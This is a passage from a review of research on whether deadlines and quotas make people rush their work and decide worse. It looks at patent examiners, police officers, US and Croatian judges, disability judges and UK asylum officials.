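Case selection could produce a last day with few grants and many rejections that later turn into grants, even without haste. Examiners who worked steadily throughout the period would show this pattern if they held doubtful cases until the end and then rejected them to gain time.

The later grants don't rule this out. By Frakes and Wasserman's averages, about two-thirds of applications that examiners reject at first eventually become patents. So even if last-day rejections were as sound as the others, a gap of 10.4 points at the first decision would shrink to about 3.4 points by the end. The actual gap was 1.8 points, so examiners reversed last-day rejections only slightly more often than others.

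Frakes and Wasserman also found almost no difference between last-day applications and others in how often they came from larger companies or followed an earlier filing abroad. This suggests that the general mix of cases was similar, but neither feature is of much use in judging whether a case is a close call.

The estimates based on examiners' yearly habits are more persuasive. Examiners allowed fewer applications at the first decision in years when they bunched more of their decisions at the end of quota periods. This difference is about three-quarters the size of the original gap. It is hard to explain by reordering alone, because moving grants to earlier days and rejections to the last day wouldn't change the total number of grants over the year. It could still reflect a habit of rejecting borderline applications to gain time, or a bad year in which an examiner fell behind for other reasons.

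Nakajima and colleagues argue that timing alone can't reveal present bias, because waiting is sometimes sensible when more information may turn up. So they looked at how often first decisions failed, meaning that the examiner had to follow them with another non-final rejection. Among biotechnology examiners from 2001 to 2009, failures were about 1.5 times as common at the end of a period as at the beginning.

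Nakajima and colleagues then compared ordinary periods with those that contained a federal holiday. They reasoned that losing a day would hardly affect someone who leaves everything until the last few days, but would affect a steady worker. Examiners who failed more often in ordinary periods did tend to worsen less in the short ones. The researchers estimated from this pattern that more than half of the examiners were present-biased. They also found no sign that examiners had moved difficult cases into neighbouring periods.

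However, this test assumes that a holiday leaves the quota unchanged. Nakajima and colleagues found no significant drop in first decisions per examiner during holiday periods, which supports that assumption. But under USPTO rules in 2025, a holiday reduced an examiner's examining time, and so the amount of work due. If the same was true in the 2000s, examiners weren't under much more time pressure in the short periods than in the others, which would explain why the odds of failure rose by only about 1% in the short periods.

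### Working from home

From 2006, the Patent Office let examiners work from home at least four days a week if they had at least two years' service and good ratings, and gave up their desks. The programme grew from 500 examiners to more than 2,600 by 2011. Participants kept the same quotas, but supervisors saw much less of them.

Examiners started working from home at different times, so Frakes and Wasserman could compare how each examiner's habits changed with how they changed among colleagues who hadn't just moved. They predicted that examiners with poor self-control would bunch more of their work at the end of the quota period when working from home. The table shows changes in percentage points, compared with more than four years before the move. The two columns on grants combine separate estimates from their results.

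| Time | Share of first decisions made on the last day | Grant rate on other days | Grant rate on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the move | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Year of the move | +6.5 | +6.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 year after | +4.6 | +7.4 | −2.0 |
| 2 years after | +1.6 | +8.0 | −4.2 |
| 3 years after | +1.1 | +9.2 | −7.1 |
| 4 or more years after | −0.3 | +8.0 | −9.8 |

Bunching rose by about 6 points in the year examiners began working from home, after changing little in the years before. Working from home shouldn't give an examiner more close calls, so this is fairly good evidence that some of the surge came from putting work off. It isn't conclusive, because examiners at home might also have submitted finished work in larger batches. The effect faded within about three years, perhaps because examiners learned to manage their time.

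Haste explains the grant figures less well. If the extra bunching had led to more shotgun rejections, the grant rate on the last day should have dropped immediately. It barely changed in the year of the move, while the rate on other days rose by more than 3 percentage points. This could happen if examiners left cases they were going to reject anyway until the last day, which would raise the proportion of grants on the other days. If about half of these examiners' first decisions came on the last day, their overall grant rate hardly changed.

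The timing is also hard to explain. The gap between the last day and other days began to widen before the move and was widest four or more years after it, when bunching had returned to its old level. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners may have developed a lasting tendency to rush, but a lasting habit of sorting cases would fit the timing at least as well.

The telework results are stronger evidence that examiners delayed their work than that they made bad decisions. The published version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman's *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020), is more cautious than the working paper. It attributes "at least some portion" of the surge to procrastination.

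In later work, Frakes and Wasserman argue that leaving close calls until last may itself be procrastination, since people put off the tasks they find most unpleasant. Applicants wait longer under either explanation, and both are consistent with the near disappearance of the gap in grants after the Office began rewarding speed in 2011. The choice of remedy still depends on the explanation, because a more even schedule wouldn't give examiners more time for hard cases.

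### Complaints and audits

In *Abuse of Telework Program at USPTO*, the Patent Office's chief administrative officer, Steckler, responded to four complaints from the summer of 2012 about telework and false timekeeping. Zinser told Congress in 2014 that a longer, unofficial version of the Office's findings had gone further. In interviews for that version, 71% of supervisors and 90% of 25 directors said that saving work for the end of the quarter could compromise quality.

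Zinser's staff found that in any given quarter from fiscal 2010 to 2014, about 15–20% of examiners submitted more than half of their work in the last four weeks. At an even pace, those weeks would contain about 31% of the work. An examiner who finished everything on the last day of every two-week period wouldn't be included in this count, so these figures don't show that the problem was smaller than the one Frakes and Wasserman found.

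The supervisors had little data to support their opinions. Until April 2014, the Office didn't require them to record the errors they found, so it couldn't compare rushed decisions with others. The yearly ratings didn't help either. *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices*, a 2015 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, found that an examiner could have errors in 75% or even 100% of the cases a supervisor reviewed and still be rated fully successful on quality. Supervisors had to review only four decisions per examiner in depth each year.

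Some examiners claimed credit for decisions they hadn't finished, a practice called "patent mortgaging". The examiner knowingly submits an incomplete decision, waits for administrative staff to send it back, and finishes it after the period has ended. The Office treats this as misconduct. According to Zinser, the Office received allegations against 121 examiners between October 2008 and August 2014, more than half of them in the last 11 months. Even in those months, the allegations involved fewer than 1% of examiners. Mortgaging is hard to detect, though, because most examiners have a decision sent back for innocent reasons at some point.

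### Higher targets from October 2025

The Patent Office has since raised its targets to reduce the backlog. Squires (2026), the Office's director, testified that the number of unexamined applications fell from a record of almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of September 2025. The target for September 2026 was about 688,000. The Office also set a yearly goal to virtually eliminate applications that would otherwise wait more than 36 months for a first examination.

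For the fiscal year that began in October 2025, the USPTO raised the output needed for a "fully successful" rating from 95% of an examiner's goal to 100%. Output and quality now each make up 40% of the overall rating, up from 30%, while the weight given to handling cases on time fell from 30% to 10%. The Office also raised the output it expects from grade 15 examiners by about 7%. The new appraisal plan covers most of the Office's nearly 9,000 examiners (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026, *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*). Some examiners said that patent quality would slip (Robertson, 2025, *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*).

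The effect on the rush is hard to predict. Examiners have more reason to reach their output target and less to finish each case promptly, which could increase bunching. But supervisors now have to check every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out, and review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. This should make shotgun rejections riskier, although supervisors may also face a rush. The Office has also cut each examiner's queue from about three months of work to two and requires examiners to take up their oldest case every two weeks, so they have less choice about which cases to leave until the last day.

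## Do police officers write more tickets at the end of the month?

Many drivers believe that police officers write more tickets at the end of the month, but counts of police activity only weakly support this. In McDowell News' *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas*, Jillian Snider, a former New York officer, recalls people shouting from their windows that everyone should move their cars because the month was ending. Officers in one New York precinct wrote slightly more traffic tickets late in the month, but officers across the city made fewer arrests during that time. There is better evidence that officers who fall behind a target try harder afterwards, though this need not raise the total if their colleagues ease off.

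A widely shared chart from Avvo, a legal-services website, covers about 57,000 tickets in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, from January 2017 to 1 May 2018. The five busiest dates were the 28th through the 31st and the 1st, which ranked third. The late-month dates seem to fit a rush to meet a monthly quota, but a quota would not easily explain the 1st, when the count would have just restarted. Avvo suggests that officers were still feeling vigilant that day, though something else may raise ticketing around the turn of the month.

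The chart is also based on very few days. The period included only nine 31sts, so a crackdown that doubled the usual 117 tickets on one of them would raise the average for that date by 11%. Avvo only averaged the counts, and it gave no evidence that the city's officers had a monthly target.

### Tickets in one New York precinct

New York State bans ticket quotas, but the New York City Police Department can still consider an officer's past output. Under rules from 2011, supervisors assess each officer's output on the 7th, 14th and 21st of the month, and rate the officer as effective or ineffective at the end of the month. *Does the New York City Police Department Rely on Quotas?* (Auerbach, 2017) examines parking and driving tickets from 2014 and 2015 in the 81st precinct. An officer there had earlier recorded a supervisor telling officers how many tickets to write each week.

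Officers there wrote 6% more tickets a day from the 15th onward than in the first two weeks of the month. The number of crashes stayed flat, so busier roads probably weren't the reason, but crashes are a poor guide to parking offences, and the most common ticket in the city was for double parking. The difference is far smaller than the surge among patent examiners. Comparing the two halves of the month could also miss a rush, because each half contains two review dates and the halves would look much the same if officers wrote more tickets before all four.

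The extra tickets came from officers who had written fewer than the precinct's median in the previous review period. These officers may have been catching up, but Auerbach points out that the pattern could also be regression to the mean. If every officer averages 10 tickets a week, with some random variation, officers who wrote 6 last week will average 10 this week, and so will officers who wrote 14. The low group's count rises without any change in behaviour, because the researcher selected those officers after a week when their counts were low by chance.

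Auerbach therefore fitted a model that adjusted for each officer's usual rate, the day of the week, the month, holidays and the number of crashes. After that, the four review periods didn't differ significantly, so the 6% rise is weak evidence of a rush. Ticketing was higher in March, June and September, when managers rate the supervisors themselves. It was low in December, which also ends a quarter, perhaps because officers take holidays then. The data cover only two years, so I wouldn't conclude much from any single month.

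A second version of the model replaced the review period with how many tickets each officer had been above or below the median in the previous period. Officers who had been five tickets behind then wrote about 10% more than average. Those who had been at the median wrote 20% less, and those five ahead wrote 30% less. The model includes each officer's usual rate, so regression to the mean shouldn't produce this pattern. Auerbach thinks the pattern fits the complaint that officers are in a "ticket race" with their colleagues, but accepts that rotating assignments might also explain it.

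The way Auerbach put the data together may also explain some of it. Auerbach left officers out of any month in which they wrote no tickets, so officers who had written none by the 21st appear in that month's data only if they wrote one later that month. Many officers wrote few tickets, so this rule would make slow starters seem to catch up even if everyone wrote tickets at random.

### Fewer arrests late in the month

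Cauley studied a different activity, the stops in which New York police question pedestrians they suspect of a crime, using records of more than five million stops from 2003 to 2016. In the last 14 days of the month, officers made 10.1% fewer arrests than in the first 14, issued 6.9% fewer summonses and made 3.3% fewer stops that led to neither. These figures are adjusted for weekdays, holidays, weather and moonlight. Cauley attributes the decline to officers doing more early in the month because they fear missing their monthly numbers.

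The main rival explanation is the timing of welfare payments. In New York, one federal benefit arrives on the first business day of the month and food stamps arrive over the first ten banking days. If some recipients buy drugs when they have money, the police will find more crime early in the month. Drug arrests did fall the most, by 13.6%, compared with 3.9% for violent crime. However, arrests for robbery, burglary and theft also fell, by 4.9%, even though people who run out of money might steal more late in the month.

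In the most persuasive test, arrests in precincts where fewer households received benefits fell by almost the same proportion as in the whole city. Benefit payments probably still explain part of the drop in drug arrests, which was larger in high-welfare precincts on one of Cauley's two measures of welfare.

Cauley also reasoned that officers who were easing off would find it harder to ignore a radio call than something they noticed on patrol. Radio calls led to 18.5% of arrests in the first two weeks and about 19.3% in the last two. But drug arrests seldom start with a call, so a fall in drug crime would raise this share by itself. Among stops that led to no arrest or summons, where this is less of a problem, the share from radio calls rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

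A third test used the size of the people officers stopped, on the assumption that large suspects are harder to deal with. Stops late in the month were 2.8% less likely to involve someone in the heaviest group. This is consistent with officers avoiding difficult work, but the effect is small and may have other causes.

I think officers probably wrote fewer tickets late in the month, but it's less clear that they had written more early on as a precaution. If they had, the officers who were furthest ahead should have slowed down most. Cauley analysed daily totals for each precinct, which can't show whether they did.

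The two New York studies don't necessarily conflict. The stop records cover pedestrians, so they leave out ordinary traffic tickets, and officers didn't have to record a stop when they saw an offence and acted on it directly. An officer whose numbers were low in the last week of the month could have written tickets instead of looking for someone to arrest.

### Highway patrols and quota bans

At least 26 states and Washington, D.C., have laws against police quotas, according to Brennan Center for Justice figures cited by McDowell News. If quotas cause a month-end rush, a ban might remove it. In *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*, Edwards and Rushin (2024) examined about 32.6 million traffic stops by state highway patrols. They compared Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, which introduced or tightened bans on ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015, with six states that had no bans.

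Before the bans, daily tickets in the four states rose until about the 20th of the month and then declined. Afterwards they stayed mostly level until the last few days. Edwards told McDowell News that this at least dispels the rumour of a month-end increase. Edwards and Rushin are more cautious in the paper. The pattern was modest and not statistically significant, and they couldn't be certain that these patrols had ever used quotas. They also couldn't follow individual troopers, so some could have been rushing at the end of the month while others, who already had enough tickets, slowed down.

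The bans didn't reduce ticketing. The share of stops that ended in a ticket rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to the comparison states, from an average of about 44%. Edwards and Rushin suggest that officers with a quota may know when they have written enough tickets. A manager who can't set a quota may instead show everyone their colleagues' totals, which leaves officers without a number at which they can safely stop. The laws are also fairly narrow. In Rhode Island and Tennessee, for example, managers could still count tickets as long as they considered other things too.

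New York extended its quota ban to pedestrian stops in 2010, with little immediate effect. Stops began to fall steeply only around 2012, when protests and a lawsuit over the practice were drawing public attention. The law's effect is hard to isolate because these events came close together and there was no comparable city to use as a control.

The quality of stops may have improved after the highway patrol bans. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the two states with suitable records, troopers found drugs or other contraband in three to five more stops per thousand, compared with a usual rate of about six. Troopers may have chosen better cars to search, or they may have searched more cars. Either change could have produced the increase, because the measure is finds per stop, not finds per search.

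### What happens after a missed target?

Reeves (2024), in *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior*, had useful data on the targets set for Washington State Patrol troopers between 2010 and 2018 and on how close each trooper came to meeting them. The targets were usually eight to ten violations per shift, averaged over the month, so a trooper could make up for a quiet day with a busy one.

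Reeves compared troopers who had just missed the target with those who had just met it. Their totals were nearly the same, so regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally, which avoids the problem in the New York precinct. Troopers who had just missed the target were 3.2 percentage points more likely to meet it the following month. The gap was 4.8 points for those at risk of missing it twice in a row.

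This comparison would be misleading if troopers could choose which side of the target they finished on. Apparently they can't control their totals that closely, because Reeves found no cluster of troopers just above the target. By contrast, half of patent examiners finished in the narrow band above their first bonus threshold.

Much of the extra output came from minor violations, such as those involving licences, equipment and paperwork, rather than speeding or dangerous driving. Troopers who had just missed were also 1.4 percentage points more likely to take over a week to file a crash report. They caught up partly by choosing easier violations and partly by neglecting work that managers tracked less closely.

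Reeves also looked for a change within the month, using crashes as interruptions. Dealing with a crash leaves a trooper less time to write tickets, which matters more near the end of the month. Reeves compared what these troopers did next with what colleagues did on the same shift and in the same area without a crash to attend.

Troopers who had just missed the previous target favoured enforcement throughout the month, while those who had just met it favoured enforcement more and more as the month-end approached. Troopers well above the target changed less, although there were fewer of them and the estimates were noisier. This is the best evidence of month-end pressure in any of these studies. But it concerns what troopers did in the hours after a crash, so it doesn't show how many more tickets drivers get at the end of the month.

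The finding helps reconcile the flat or falling totals with what officers report. Cauley quotes a New York officer who said that colleagues without an arrest or enough summonses at the end of the month faced pressure to "find something". Officers who are behind can face that pressure even if the department as a whole is writing fewer tickets.

### Fewer but better arrests at the end of a shift

The end of a shift is a different kind of deadline, because no one counts output then. It matters because an arrest takes hours to process. In Dallas, an officer has to stay with the suspect throughout jail intake, so an arrest late in the shift usually means working overtime. The overtime pay averages $180, about two-thirds of a day's earnings. Critics have long suspected officers of making poor arrests to earn it, a practice known as "collars for dollars".

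Chalfin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Professional Motivations in the Public Sector*, found the opposite pattern towards the end of a shift. They linked arrests by Dallas patrol officers from 2015 to early 2019 with overtime and court records. Arrests fell by about 30% as a shift ended, but the people officers did arrest were more likely to be convicted and to be sentenced to jail or prison. Because shifts in the same district overlapped, the researchers could separate the effect of a shift ending from the effect of the time of day.

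The researchers think officers let weaker cases go because they wanted to go home. Officers also made slightly fewer late arrests on days when they had a second job to get to, which supports this explanation. The researchers present evidence against tiredness and department policy as explanations. Their model implies that officers who didn't mind overtime would make 70% more arrests, with a conviction rate 7% lower.

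The model also implies that more arrests of lower quality late in a shift wouldn't prove that officers were chasing overtime, a practice known as "collars for dollars". An early arrest takes an officer off the street for hours in which they could have made a better one. An officer who cared only about making good arrests, and didn't mind staying late, would therefore be choosier early in the shift than at the end.

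The Dallas result is case selection, as the term is used for other reviewers. Time pressure changed which arrests officers made, and the average quality of those arrests went up.

### How does this differ from a desk with a backlog?

A police officer's output depends more on chance than a patent examiner's does. An officer who ignores a speeding driver can't ticket that driver at the end of the month instead, so putting work off is riskier for police.

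The contrast is weaker for minor offences. An officer who needs a few more tickets can nearly always find another double-parked car or expired registration, much as an examiner can pick up another file. I expect month-end rushes to be most common for these offences, and the Washington troopers who had missed their targets did turn to minor violations.

Officers can also let a doubtful case go for good, while a reviewer with a backlog can only postpone it until someone decides it. The Dallas officers had no arrest quota, so when time was short they could drop the weakest arrests, and the average quality of their arrests improved. A reviewer who also has a quota to meet can't make fewer decisions just because time is short.

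## Do judges clear cases before reporting dates, and are those rulings worse?

Judges in the United States and Croatia close noticeably more cases just before reporting dates. It is less clear that these rulings are worse, because the evidence is mainly modest differences in how often parties appeal them and how often higher courts uphold them.

Like a patent examiner, a judge with a backlog always has another case to take up. But a poor ruling is harder to correct than a poor first rejection of a patent application, because someone who loses a lawsuit has to appeal to another court.

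### What goes on the six-month list

The six-month list names US federal judges who, on 31 March or 30 September, have motions pending for more than six months or cases open for more than three years. A motion is a request for a ruling during a case. Most of the research is about motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial.

A motion also gets 30 days' grace, so a judge has at least 214 days to decide it, according to *Take Down the List* (Thomas, 2018), a review in the online journal Jotwell.

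The list is meant to reduce delays in judges' decisions through adverse publicity (Geyh, 1993, *Adverse Publicity as a Means of Reducing Judicial Decision-Making Delay*). One judge called it a "report of shame".

Petkun's *Nudges for Judges* uses two simple models to explain how publicity about speed might lower quality. In one, Congress can easily see how long a judge takes but not how fair the judge is. If fairness takes time, a judge who hopes for promotion will work more on speed and less on fairness as the reward for speed grows. The other adds the list to the model of a judge who procrastinates over a single order. The judge can keep working on the order after the list date and accept the embarrassment, or issue it beforehand and lose the chance to improve it. Judges who issue the order to stay off the list never put in more total effort than they otherwise would have, and may put in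 less.

### The last week before the list

Nancy Gertner, a former judge, worried that the six-month list was leading judges to dismiss cases they would otherwise have kept. She suggested the research that became *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (2020), by de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman. They used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017, which cover years before and after Congress created the list. They also coded a sample of summary judgment motions by hand.

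Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the last week before each list date. On average, the list shortened the time to decide a motion by 10 to 30 days. But motions for which the date was least pressing took longer than they would have without the list.

Thomas reviewed a 2018 draft of the study that gave a slightly wider range, 10 to 40 days. In that draft, the three-year limit didn't make cases close sooner, probably because judges already closed most cases within three years. Closures still spiked in list weeks, so judges may have moved many of them by only a few days or weeks, with little benefit to the people waiting.

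A judge who missed one date also had little reason to hurry until the next. When judges failed to decide motions before the March list, they left about 20% of them until roughly three weeks before the September list. Navy recruiters similarly eased off just after winning a prize.

In the draft, the signs of judicial error look large. Higher courts were 40% more likely to send back a case that a judge had closed in a list week. Rulings near the list date were also 18% more likely to favour defendants. A judge who is short of time has some reason to grant a defendant's motion, because doing so can end the whole case.

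Case selection could produce both differences, though. Judges trying to stay off the list will turn to long-pending cases, which may be harder than the rest. The researchers found that no particular type of case was more common at the deadline. This makes case selection a somewhat less likely explanation, but cases of the same type can differ a lot in difficulty. In the published article, they describe the evidence of error as only "suggestive".

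### Six more months, three more weeks

Petkun reduces this problem by comparing motions filed just before and just after a cutoff. Those filed after it had about six more months before they could appear on a list. The results in *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* cover summary judgment motions filed from 2005 to 2014.

The six extra months added about 0.77 months, or a little over three weeks, to an average time to ruling of 5.4 months. This increase of about 14% falls within the range that de Figueiredo and colleagues found in their much smaller sample. The effect is small partly because the average motion gets a ruling well before the earliest date it could be listed.

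The estimate is also fairly robust. It stayed between 0.72 and 0.81 months whether Petkun compared motions filed within one week of the cutoffs or within seven weeks. It barely changed when Petkun left out motions filed within 18 days of a cutoff, the ones lawyers are most likely to have timed.

In the 2021 version, Petkun also compared motions by how much time they had before they could appear on a list. The table shows how much longer judges took on the other motions than on those with less than eight months.

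| Time before the motion could appear on a list | Extra time to decide it |
|---|---|
| 8–9 months | 0.22 months |
| 9–10 months | 0.36 months |
| 10–11 months | 0.51 months |
| 11–12 months | 0.64 months |
| 12–13 months | 0.63 months |

Judges took a few days longer for each extra month they had before the reporting date, up to about 11 months. Beyond that, more time made no difference, as one would expect if a distant date has little influence.

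The main weakness is that 47% of the roughly 476,000 motions in the 2021 version had no known decision date. Motions with and without a date had almost the same average time before listing, which suggests that the gaps have little to do with the list. When Petkun filled the gaps with the date the whole case closed, the estimates with full controls fell to 0.34 and 0.46 months and were no longer statistically significant. But cases last about 23 months on average, so a closing date can be far from the date of the ruling. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 months, which includes the original result.

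Litigants presumably care more about when the whole case ends than when any one motion is decided. In the 2021 estimates with the fullest controls, motions with the most time before the reporting date took 0.61 months longer than those with the least, but their cases took only 0.28 months longer. Roughly half of the time saved on the motion therefore seems to be lost later in the case, although the estimate for whole cases is imprecise. Petkun (2026) also reports that later delays offset some of the saving. The total saving on motions is about 4%, based on the bunching estimate.

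Younger, female and non-white judges responded more strongly to the list. Younger judges may care more about publicity because they have more of their careers ahead of them, but the difference in speed alone isn't enough to confirm that.

### Do higher courts uphold the slower rulings more often?

Higher courts upheld rulings about 4 percentage points more often when judges had six more months before listing. Judges granted and denied motions at about the same rates either way, and how often parties appealed did not detectably change.

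The 4-point difference is less certain than the three-week one. It is 3 or 4 points when Petkun compares motions filed within three to six weeks of a cutoff, but zero when she compares only those filed within one week. Motions filed that close together should be the most alike, but there are fewer of them, so the one-week estimate could be off by about 4 points in either direction. Petkun also found no clear difference at false cutoffs a month or two from the real ones, which makes it less likely that seasonal variation explains the result.

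Higher courts can uphold more rulings without reversing fewer, because some appeals end in neither result. In the 2021 version, higher courts upheld 45% of the appealed rulings on motions filed by defendants and reversed 7%. With six more months, the share upheld rose by 5 to 8 points, depending on the method, while the share reversed changed by about 1 point at most. Most of the increase must therefore have come from appeals that would otherwise have ended in neither result. If judges were making far fewer mistakes, reversals should have fallen more clearly.

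The 2026 article reports that higher courts were more likely to reverse rulings on the most exposed matters, which is a more direct sign of error. The size of that increase is very important because reversals were so rare in the earlier version.

The list can also hurry only motions that would otherwise still be waiting when the date approaches. If these were a quarter of all motions, an average difference of 4 points overall would imply a difference of 16 points among them. A list with no formal penalty could conceivably have an effect that large, but it would be surprising.

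### Monthly checks in Croatia

Many governments now set judges numerical targets. In China, judges' bonuses and promotions depend on how many cases they close and how often higher courts reverse them. Croatia's system also counts both output and rulings upheld on appeal. Chen and Nagarathinam studied 4.1 million civil and commercial cases that Croatian judges decided between 2010 and 2016.

A municipal civil judge has to earn points worth about 165 standard cases a year. A judge who is behind at the monthly check gets a written warning from the court president. Judges who beat the target improve their chances of promotion. Most judges have a queue of cases that need only a final revision or a written opinion, so they can close some quickly before the monthly check.

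Courts closed about 60% more cases on the second-to-last working day of the month than on an average day, and about twice as many on the last day. The surge appeared in every year, at each level of court studied and across types of case. It is much smaller than the surge at the US Patent Office. In a month with 21 working days, a last day with twice the usual number of closures accounts for only about 10% of the month's total.

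Parties appealed month-end rulings about 9% more often than others, an increase of 0.4 percentage points on a base of 4.3%, or one extra appeal for every 250 month-end rulings. But "month-end" here means the last ten days of the month, which include several ordinary days as well as the surge. If seven of those ten days are working days, only about 40% of the closures fall on the last two working days. If rulings from those two days caused all the extra appeals, their appeal rate would be about 1 percentage point higher than usual, which is still modest.

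Judges may also issue different kinds of ruling late in the month. Losers of contested cases often have a reason to appeal, while people seldom appeal settlements they agreed to. If contested judgments made up more of the month-end closures, appeals would rise even if judges took just as much care. Adjusting for the weekday, week, month and year can't remove such a difference between cases closed early and late in the same month, although Chen and Nagarathinam stress that these adjustments hardly change their estimate. It is more reassuring that appeals also rose when they compared rulings by the same judge, and when they looked only at cases in which both sides had lawyers.

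They are also collecting published judgments to see whether month-end opinions are shorter or cite fewer laws and precedents. If so, this and the shorter gap between the last hearing and the ruling would together be stronger evidence that judges rush these decisions.

### Did month-end rulings cost firms a third of their profits?

Chen and Nagarathinam matched the cases to the accounts of about 248,000 defendant firms. They estimate that after a month-end ruling, a firm's profits were about a third lower than those of comparable firms whose cases had closed earlier in the month.

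In the main estimates, profits at firms with month-end rulings stayed flat rather than falling by a third, while profits at the other firms rose by 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, or about 49%. A full explanation would have to cover why firms did so well after rulings on other days, such as the 10th of the month.

The profit measure could account for part of the gap. It is the logarithm of profit plus one, which is undefined for a firm with a substantial loss, so loss-making firms may have dropped out. If each of the 248,000 firms had one figure before the ruling and one after it, there would be nearly 497,000 observations, but the main estimates use only about 264,000.

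The measure also gives great weight to tiny profits. A firm whose profit rises from 0 to 1,000 gains 6.9 on this scale, ten times as much as a firm that goes from 1 million to 2 million. If 6% of the firms with earlier rulings went from 0 to 1,000 and nothing else changed in either group, the two groups would differ by about 0.4, almost exactly the gap in the study, although hardly any money was involved.

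The appeals don't suggest such large losses either. If the one extra appeal in every 250 rulings came from a firm that lost all its profit, average profit would fall by only 0.4%. Firms may accept bad rulings without appealing, but rulings throughout the last part of the month would have to be very damaging to lower average profits by a third. Careless judges should also sometimes rule wrongly for the defendant.

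The firms showed no similar gap in the year before the ruling, and the gap was larger when someone appealed. Both findings support a real effect. Lawsuits mostly move money from one side to the other, so matching gains among plaintiff firms would help to confirm it, but Chen and Nagarathinam give results only for defendants. For now, their evidence for the surge is strong and their evidence for extra appeals is reasonable, but the profit figure is too fragile to use as an estimate of the harm.

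### Disability judges and the easy decision

US judges who hear claims for disability benefits have a yearly goal instead of a monthly check. In 2007, the Social Security Administration said it expected each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this expectation had not changed even though case files had grown. The Social Security Administration said it had based the range on past trends and the views of some regional managers.

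The judges' union sued in 2013. *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (BenefitsPRO, 2013) reported that the agency called the range a productivity goal, while the union called it an illegal quota that required more than two decisions every working day. According to the lawsuit, to clear cases faster, judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied. Randall Frye, the union's president, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "the easy way out is to pay the case". An award might take three pages to explain, and a denial takes longer.

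Rushed patent examiners, by contrast, seem more likely to reject applications. Both accounts can be true if people short of time choose whichever decision is quicker or less risky for them.

If Frye is right, appeals would be a poor way to detect the problem, because people who wrongly receive benefits won't appeal. But the union was arguing for a lighter workload, and its account doesn't show how often judges gave in to the pressure. A cluster of yearly totals just above 500 would be evidence that judges respond to the goal, but not that they decided the last cases badly. Following each judge through the year would be more informative. If the goal distorts decisions, award rates should rise late in the year among judges still short of 500, but not among those who have already passed it.

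### The push to clear old asylum claims

In December 2022, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set a much more public deadline. He pledged to clear all asylum claims made before 28 June 2022 by the end of 2023. There were more than 90,000 of these claims, according to *The asylum backlog*, an analysis by the think tank IPPR. Officials decide these claims rather than judges, but their work is similar. They interview the claimant, weigh the evidence and write a decision that the claimant may be able to challenge before a tribunal.

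As the government's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, Neal (2024) examined the effort in *An inspection of asylum casework*. By the end of November 2023, older claims had fallen by 82% since June 2022, to 18,366. The average official completed about ten interviews or decisions in October 2023, up from about four the previous December. Meanwhile, newer claims, which didn't count towards the pledge, had grown to 91,000.

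Neal was concerned that the Home Office had pursued the target "at all costs". Managers were supposed to check a random 3.5% of decisions, but they missed that figure every month from November 2022 to September 2023. One manager said they had paused the checks so specialists could help new staff. New officials also needed only three good decisions, instead of five, before specialists stopped checking everything they wrote.

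Officials could also close a claim by treating it as withdrawn, for instance when they had lost contact with the claimant or the claimant had missed an interview. Withdrawals, including those by claimants who chose to drop their claims, made up 22% of all decisions from June 2022. In February 2023, an internal review found fault with 28 of the 49 decisions it examined to treat a claim as withdrawn. In four cases, officials had sent the invitation to an interview and the letter about missing it on the same day. Staff formally checked only one withdrawn claim in the year to October 2023. Some managers called these withdrawals "kicking the can down the road", because claimants could return and ask the department to reopen their claims.

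In the same year, 60% of the decisions that staff checked received one of the top two grades, against a target of 75%. The Home Office's *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) said the department had sped up the work "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system".

Neal's inspection ended in October, so it can't show whether quality fell further in the final weeks. If quality did fall, the reason may be that the claims were harder by then. The department had created a faster process, often using a questionnaire instead of an interview, for people from five countries whose claims it granted at least 95% of the time. This left a larger share of complicated claims for the end of the year.

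If the date itself had been the main problem, quality should have recovered quickly in 2024. Tuckett (2026), a later chief inspector, published a follow-up with the same title as Neal's. It gives these results from random checks of decisions on adults' claims:

| Period | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
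| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

Quality improved slowly, and the share of wrong decisions hardly changed. Tuckett blames hurried recruitment with lower entry standards, short training, pressure for output and the way officials conduct interviews. In March 2023, for example, the department introduced a two-hour limit on interviews, and it kept a version of it after the deadline. So the push may have done lasting harm, more through the people the department hired and the practices it adopted than through a rush in the last few days.

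These scores are only a rough guide. For the year to October 2025, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, while Tuckett's inspectors put the figure at 54%. In a separate exercise in August and September 2025, the department's own specialists looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 didn't contain enough evidence to support a decision. The sample was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with only 6% of decisions being wrong.

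New asylum appeals also rose, from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. Officials were making many more decisions by then, so appeals would have risen even if quality had stayed the same. Tuckett says more work is needed to find out whether poorer decisions added to the increase.

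## Do drugs, contracts and loans approved in a rush turn out worse?

Mistakes by judges and patent examiners often come to light only if someone objects. A dangerous drug or a bad loan is harder to overlook, because patients fall ill or the borrower stops paying. Most studies of drug, contract and loan approvals find worse results after a rush. The evidence is fairly good for bank loans and government computing projects. It is disputed for drugs, and staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have published analyses that find no reliable link.

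### The FDA's deadlines

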